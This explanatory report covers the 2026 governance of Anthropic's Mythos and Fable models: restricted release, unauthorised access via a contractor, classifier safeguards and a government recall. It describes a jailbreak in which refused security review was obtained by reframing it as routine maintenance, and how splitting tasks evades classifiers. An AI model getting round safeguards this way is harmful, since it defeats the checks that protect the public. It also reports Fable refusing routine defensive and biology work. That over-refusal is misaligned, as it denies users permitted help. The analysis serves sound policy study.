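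SB 53 allows Cal OES to let companies choose to comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of California's reporting rules, if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent and the document is meant to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal rule need not require any report to California, so the state might learn of these companies' incidents only if the federal government chose to share them.

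## April 2026: Mythos Preview, given to selected organisations and reached by others

On 7 April 2026, three months after California's reporting law took effect, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had comparable tools. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

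### Why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The company feared the model might damage internal systems, so it reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. It had never held such a review before. Staff later found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them with almost no human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these skills as the main reason for restricting access.

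Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, and the company thought the catastrophic risks covered by that policy were still low. It restricted the model based on its own judgement about hacking, without a threshold written in advance. It said it would offer models this capable more widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

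Most of the standard tests had become too easy for Mythos Preview. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, it solved each of the 35 challenges Anthropic used on all ten attempts. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in real software from a description. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

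The larger change was in writing exploits, code that uses a flaw to attack a program. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the experiment was repeated. The test left out some of Firefox's protections, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already patched. Across all the Firefox tests, Mythos Preview could exploit four different bugs and Opus 4.6 only one, so the jump from 2 to 181 mostly reflects greater reliability.

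Mythos Preview also found flaws that people had missed for decades. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine that accepted a connection. Carlini and colleagues found it in a search of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed, so an attacker would have to pay for the others too. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, despite five million passes by automated testing tools. Anthropic presented it as a leading example at the launch, although Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

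Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine separate flaws into a complete attack worried them most.

### What outside testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16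 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but the institute could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones. The model initially failed the institute's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, but in a later test the version that Anthropic's partners received completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Other outside testers, whose results are in Anthropic's system card, found that the model could not discover a new way out of an up-to-date and properly configured sandbox.

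In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered equally capable, was about three months ahead. Some of those sceptics had looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others at tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

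Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large software organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of extra searching at the time, and OpenAI had a similar programme, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security start-up AISLE showed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw that somebody has already located is easier than finding it. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

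Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both save a lot of human work. But the model's clearest improvement was in writing exploits, and defenders could already find many flaws with public models, so the case for keeping it from attackers is stronger than the case that defenders urgently needed it.

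### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Digital Today, citing TechCrunch, reported that the US government was among the first 50 partners, but Anthropic's announcement mentioned only ongoing discussions with US officials.

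Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use. After that they would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A scan that read 20 million tokens and wrote 2 million would cost $750. Anthropic also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

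Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, protect individual devices and carry out penetration tests. In a penetration test, a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, so a model that refused to help with attacks would be of little use.

For this reason Anthropic monitored requests but did not block them. Its classifiers watched for three kinds:

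- prohibited requests, such as building a computer worm, for which there is almost never a good reason;
- high-risk requests with some legitimate uses, such as writing an exploit;
- requests that are usually harmless, such as looking for flaws.

Anthropic planned to block the first kind, and most or many of the second, in a general release. Glasswing therefore depended heavily on choosing trustworthy users. Monitoring could reveal misuse after it began, but anyone who wrongly gained access would face fewer barriers than a user of a public model.

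On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Many were in industries mostly missing from the first group, including power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check how well it had applied its security requirements. A week later, Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to vetted partners, and in October it moved Glasswing's members into a broader verification programme.

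### Thousands of flaws and far fewer repairs

Partners handle the flaws they find in their own products. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and it reports what it finds through a form of coordinated disclosure:

1. A Claude model examines the code and lists possible flaws.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces a flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without this step, in some cases because they asked for them.
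3. The maintainer receives the report, with a suggested patch if Anthropic has one.
4. Anthropic publishes the flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

Anthropic could not describe most of its findings at launch, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. For some of the findings, it published a cryptographic hash of a document describing the flaw. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the one published in April, which confirms that the text existed then. This prevents Anthropic from inventing the discovery afterwards, but it does not show that the flaw is real or serious.

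On 22 May, 45 days after the launch, Anthropic published a first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

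The open-source figures are more complete. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November. The totals include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
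| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The percentages make maintainers look slower than they are, because some of the reports were only days old. The flaws reported by May give a fairer measure. Even if all 629 patches in November had been for those 1,596 flaws, 967 of them, or 61%, would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 were probably false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But these probably don't account for most of the 967, because outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked.

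The model's severity ratings proved less reliable than they first appeared. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts had given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

Anthropic wrote in May that verifying, reporting and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code worked much faster. Customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

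It is also hard to tell from the counts how many flaws only Anthropic would have found. The security company VulnCheck noticed that some patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports, and that AISLE had found and fixed one flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. An earlier VulnCheck search found 40 public vulnerability records credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing. Most findings were still secret then, so the low number is weak evidence about what the project had achieved.

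When two teams find the same flaw independently, an attacker may find it too, which is a reason to shorten the period of secrecy. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, flaws reported from 1 January 2027 will normally become public after 30 days if they are high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. Anthropic can give a maintainer 14 more days, and it will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The new deadlines will be hard on volunteers who already struggle to meet 90 days, although Anthropic promises to agree a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

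### The case for arming defenders first

*Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 proposal with three settings for sharing models that can hack, called its approach differential access, meaning that the developer gives defenders better access to a dangerous ability than it gives everyone else. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described Glasswing as a differential access programme in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Glasswing was closest to the proposal's strictest setting, because Anthropic refused access by default and made exceptions for selected defenders.

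Carlini and colleagues supplied the main argument for doing this with Mythos Preview. The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack, so other companies that make similar improvements will probably get it too. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can use such models to remove flaws before they release their software. The danger is in the transition, when attackers could use the models on the large amount of flawed code already in use. A head start for defenders should make that period less harmful, particularly if they begin with widely used software such as Linux, where one fix protects every machine that installs the update.

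Their precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because somebody still has to work out how to turn a fuzzer's crash into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview can often do that as well.

Whether the head start was long enough depends on how quickly maintainers repair their software and how quickly rivals catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Judging by the repair figures for November, much open-source software will probably still have known flaws by then, and users will have to install the patches after the flaws are fixed. Anthropic said it would gradually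 shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Glasswing had about 200 organisations, and Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would eventually need the most advanced tools.

### Objections to Glasswing

Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could use the most capable hacking model then available, and it started with some of the richest firms in the world. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over smaller competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the model through their cloud services. The best argument for choosing these companies is that so many people use their products that repairing them helps a large part of the public. This justifies giving them access, but not leaving the choice to the company that sells the model. Anthropic suggested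 that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be the right home for projects like Glasswing.

Countries outside the programme have a similar complaint. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, a repost from TechCrunch, gives the Financial Times's partial list of participating countries. The 14 named are all friendly to the United States and include Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but none are in Africa or Latin America. Hospitals and banks elsewhere benefit from fixes to Microsoft software and Linux, but the programme does not help them with flaws in locally written software. Anthropic said it would extend the programme to many more places. But it also argued at the launch that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which requires withholding access from some countries.

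Glasswing gives volunteer maintainers more work than they can handle. Anthropic donated $4 million, which was 4% of the value of the free model use it offered for finding flaws. It has since partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers deal with reports, and it lets maintainers apply for access to the model. But 63% of the reports it had sent by November had no outside check, which left maintainers to do more of the sorting.

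Others thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to attract attention, as critics had said of OpenAI and GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI was a direct competitor and had itself once withheld a model as too dangerous. An expert quoted in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Marcus, complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear how much people had helped the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had earlier made an alarming video about the model, put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50".

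The complaint about secrecy was stronger in April than by June. By then a government institute had tested Mythos Preview, several partners had published their experiences, and Epoch AI had included unflattering results such as curl's in its review. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that a general release would probably have forced everyone to patch much faster. Anthropic gained publicity from the restriction, so its motives are hard to separate, but the independent results do not depend on them.

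### The unauthorised access

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on one unnamed person and documents the news agency had viewed. The unauthorised users met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where they looked for information about unreleased AI models. They reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, using information from an earlier leak and help from someone who worked for the contractor.

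| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | The group starts using the model | Bloomberg's unnamed source and documents |
| By 21 April | The group shows Bloomberg that it has access | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
| 21 April | Bloomberg publishes its story, and Anthropic says it is investigating | The story and Anthropic's statement |
| Unclear | Anthropic first learns of the access | – |
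| Unclear | The access ends | – |

In its statement, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that the company gave the same statement to Agence France-Presse that day. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of activity beyond the vendor's environment. Anthropic therefore confirmed that it was investigating, but not that the outsiders had used the model.

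The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had gained access. Other details are less certain, including the claims that it began on 7 April, used the model regularly and did not attack anyone with it. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, citing TechCrunch, says that a person Bloomberg interviewed worked for the contractor and that the group relied on this person's access. That person would have a strong reason to describe the group as harmless. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* attributes to Bloomberg the further claims that the group avoided hacking partly so that Anthropic would not notice it, and that it could also use other unreleased models. If the first is true, Anthropic's monitoring discouraged hacking but did not reveal that unauthorised people were using the model.

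A commentary in Fortune dated the access to February, but Bloomberg's account placed it on the day of the public announcement in April. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. The trade publication VKTR later noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the company had shut the group out, or whether the group had used the model's hacking abilities.

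It is also unclear how the inquiry ended, and whether Anthropic told its partners or any government before Bloomberg published. Nobody can calculate how long Anthropic took to disclose the access without knowing when it discovered it. If Anthropic learned of the access from Bloomberg's reporters, it acknowledged the problem almost at once but had failed to detect it for up to 14 days. If it already knew, it had kept the matter from the public until a journalist asked. Either way, the public first heard from the press, as it had with the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. On the facts as described, California's SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the access.

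David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". With that many people, a leak is likely even if each person poses little risk. If 2,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 86%. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so. That is possible, but he offered no evidence, and access by a chat group with a helper at a contractor shows little about what a foreign government has done.

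Schappert (2026), in the Fortune commentary *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, asked what would have happened if the intruders had been criminals. Schappert thought the larger problem was that companies could not patch their software as fast as AI could find and exploit its flaws. The unauthorised access also hurt Anthropic's reputation for care, especially as it was the second lapse involving the same model. Fortune had first learned that Mythos existed from a database Anthropic had left open to the public.

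Anthropic could cut the group off once it identified the accounts, but preventing similar access in future is harder. The security requirements it announced in June applied to organisations joining Glasswing, whereas the group in April had reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

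## June 2026: the launch, recall and return of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, two months after restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Anthropic released an equally capable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Trump administration about it. On 12 June the government issued an order that led Anthropic to shut the model off for everyone, three days after its release. The model returned on 1 July.

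### One model, two products

Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Claude Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went only to vetted users, starting with the members of Project Glasswing who already had Mythos Preview. In its launch post, Anthropic also promised some biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones left in place. Both versions cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so a scan that cost $750 with Mythos Preview would cost $300.

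This design lets a developer choose protections for each group of users without training separate models. But it also means that only the safeguards prevent ordinary Fable users from using the abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

Before the launch, outside researchers whom Anthropic paid to look for universal jailbreaks found none in more than 1,000 hours. An Anthropic partner sent Fable harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model refused every request. But Anthropic disclosed at the launch that the British government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first session.

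### How the safeguards work together

Fable's safety classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flags a request, an older public model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. An attacker who triggers a classifier therefore gets no more than Opus 4.8 already offers, while a legitimate user who does so by accident still gets an answer, though probably a worse one.

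According to Anthropic, Fable's classifiers should block clearly harmful cybersecurity requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for vulnerabilities. They also block requests that are probably harmless but fall within a safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

As an invented example of what the margin does, suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and a company receives 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones. If it blocks everything above 80, it might miss 50 harmful requests and block 1,000 harmless ones. Lowering the limit to 50 might reduce the misses to 5 but block 40,000 harmless requests. The lower limit also helps against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak takes 20 points off a request's score, a request that should score 90 would score 70, which gets past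 a limit of 80 but not a limit of 50. A less dangerous request that should score 60 would score 40 and still get through.

Classifiers are weaker against an attacker who splits a task into many innocent-looking requests. To catch such attacks, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through other companies' cloud services. Its staff can search these records for new jailbreaks and for harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It acknowledged that the policy had "real costs" with customers.

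According to Anthropic, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average could hide a much higher rate among people whose work resembles hacking. If security specialists accounted for 3% of sessions and triggered the classifiers every time, the average could still be below 5%. The Context (2026) reported a complaint from Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team, that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Pixee's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute found that Fable passed routine defensive work, such as investigating break-ins, to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Biologists were affected too, because Anthropic had Fable send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had expected some false alarms at first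 and was working to reduce them, but had wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it safely could.

### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was a founding partner in Project Glasswing. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes how Amazon's researchers tested Fable. Luta's founder, Katie Moussouris, wrote it after Anthropic showed her the researchers' paper. The researchers gave Fable open-source programs with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to examine the code for security problems, but it cooperated when they presented the task as routine maintenance. They then turned its answers into test scripts by hand, in several steps. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a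 flaw.

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who said that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked for feedback before the call.

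Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called government officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It is unclear what those companies reported, and Anthropic believed that officials had received only one potential jailbreak.

| Date in 2026 (US Eastern Time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
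| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
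| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The two sides also disagree about what happened that Friday afternoon. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that officials had set a 90-minute deadline without describing the threat. The order arrived more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call, so there was time for a long argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke with officials on three calls. According to the White House official, Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

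Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or any foreign national in the US. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it shut both models off for everyone.

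The government appears to have intended the letter to take the models offline. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising what the letter required, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### Did Amazon tell Anthropic first?

Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon should have gone to Anthropic first. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, but they give no date. Three days earlier, Jeremy Kahn (2026) had written in the same magazine that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

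Anthropic had the finding by the evening of 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Moussouris wrote that Anthropic had shared the paper with her privately and that nobody had expected an export control, which suggests that Anthropic had the paper before the order arrived. The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), called the document the White House's report, but Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so Amazon is more likely to be the source.

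Amazon therefore probably told Anthropic by 12 June, but no public evidence shows whether it did so before Jassy spoke to Bessent on the 11th. Even if it did, Anthropic had at most two days before that conversation, assuming the researchers began testing after the public launch. That is far less than the 45 days CERT/CC allows or Project Zero's 90. A developer can repair a hosted model faster than most software, but two days is hardly enough to reproduce a finding, agree on what it means and test a fix.

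### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. It tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon had reached only a borderline task inside the safeguards and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. It said that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release a new model, because every company's safeguards have such weaknesses.

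On 12 June, Anthropic described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It did not mention the exploit code, which it disclosed on 30 June, or that some of the flaws, according to Moussouris, were new ones the researchers had planted. Neither omission refutes the comparison with weaker models, but officials had some reason to want more than Anthropic's own account.

A White House official told Politico that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, and felt it had "proof". A US official later said the government had also done its own tests. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's account and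 Moussouris's both contradict this. iClarified (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that there was no evidence that Amazon's researchers had reached Fable's ability to write working exploits. Anthropic's later disclosure of one demonstration qualifies that last point, but Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration, which falls far short of the full abilities of Mythos.

The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic measured how much capability this jailbreak added. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The official was therefore judging the model behind the safeguards. If a model can do enormous damage, even a harmless gap in its safeguards is a reason to worry about the next gap. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not address that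 worry. Its evidence that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak is more relevant, but Anthropic had also reported that the British institute had made progress towards one.

Amazon never publicly explained why it went to the government. A spokesperson said only that governments often asked Amazon for advice on security risks and that the company did not share the details.

Most outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic. Moussouris, who had helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, thought Fable had done exactly what defenders need by finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence,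 thought the flaws Amazon had found were far from the kind of information that usually causes alarm.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's paper, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. The signatories could judge what other models do every day, but not whether Amazon had found something worse.

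Support for the government's technical judgement came mainly from its own agencies, and officials released little of their evidence. David Sacks, a White House adviser and longtime critic of Anthropic, called the jailbreak serious and said that Amodei had refused to fix it. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, did not endorse the order but argued that policymakers need independent tests and cannot rely on companies' blog posts. Independent tests are needed just as much when a government does not publish its own.

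The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. Earlier court decisions had treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied, and the government lifted the order 18 days later.

### Why the response was so blunt

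When Fable returned, Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a shared way to describe a jailbreak's severity, which left governments with no agreed standard for when to act. On this view, a government is more likely to respond bluntly if it receives a finding before anyone has agreed how severe it is.

Much of what happened fits this account. The order came about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Amodei spent part of the calls explaining the difference between a specific bypass and a universal jailbreak, but officials did not accept that it mattered. Sources told Axios that the government was struggling to keep up with the technology, and that this had contributed to its hasty use of a broad measure instead of a targeted one (*They screwed us*, 2026).

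But officials had been considering export controls before Amazon found anything. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's launch. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Other news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. The White House said it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this customer. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn the customer's access without any such threat.

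Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported another motive for the order, a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. The story relied on one unnamed person, who did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. Anthropic said that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the order, that would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak to get help with hacking.

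Officials also accused Anthropic of not honouring an executive order of 2 June, which asked developers to submit advanced models for government review before release. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic had welcomed the order but released Fable before the review process existed. Anthropic said it had told the government about the launch several times and had received explicit approval. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the two sides were already in court over that decision. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the export controls.

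In the telecommunications case, the seriousness of the problem was also in dispute, but Anthropic cut the customer off quickly and no export controls followed. In June Anthropic argued first, and a person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the order "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. Anthropic's supporters reply that it never refused to fix anything and could not respond properly to a threat nobody had described. Complying in June also affected far more people, since Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions.

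Anthropic's explanation is therefore only partly right. Disagreement about severity mattered, but so did the government's existing distrust, the company's unwillingness to act while the argument continued, and the choice of a tool that could only remove the model entirely. A common scale would have addressed the disagreement only if both sides trusted whoever did the scoring, and in June that trust was in doubt. One source told Axios that the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and resented that Anthropic had consulted her.

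Amazon could have prevented this order by keeping the finding from the government until it and Anthropic had agreed on its severity, but that would have been a serious mistake if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials believed. A temporary restriction might have served both sides better. Anthropic already had a system for sending suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, and could have offered to redirect more requests while everyone tested the finding. That would have inconvenienced programmers for some days but kept the model available.

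The recall may also make companies slower to share findings, because a company that finds a flaw in a partner's model now knows that telling officials can lead to everyone, including its own staff, losing access to the model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the recall could discourage AI developers from being open with the government (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

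### The terms of return

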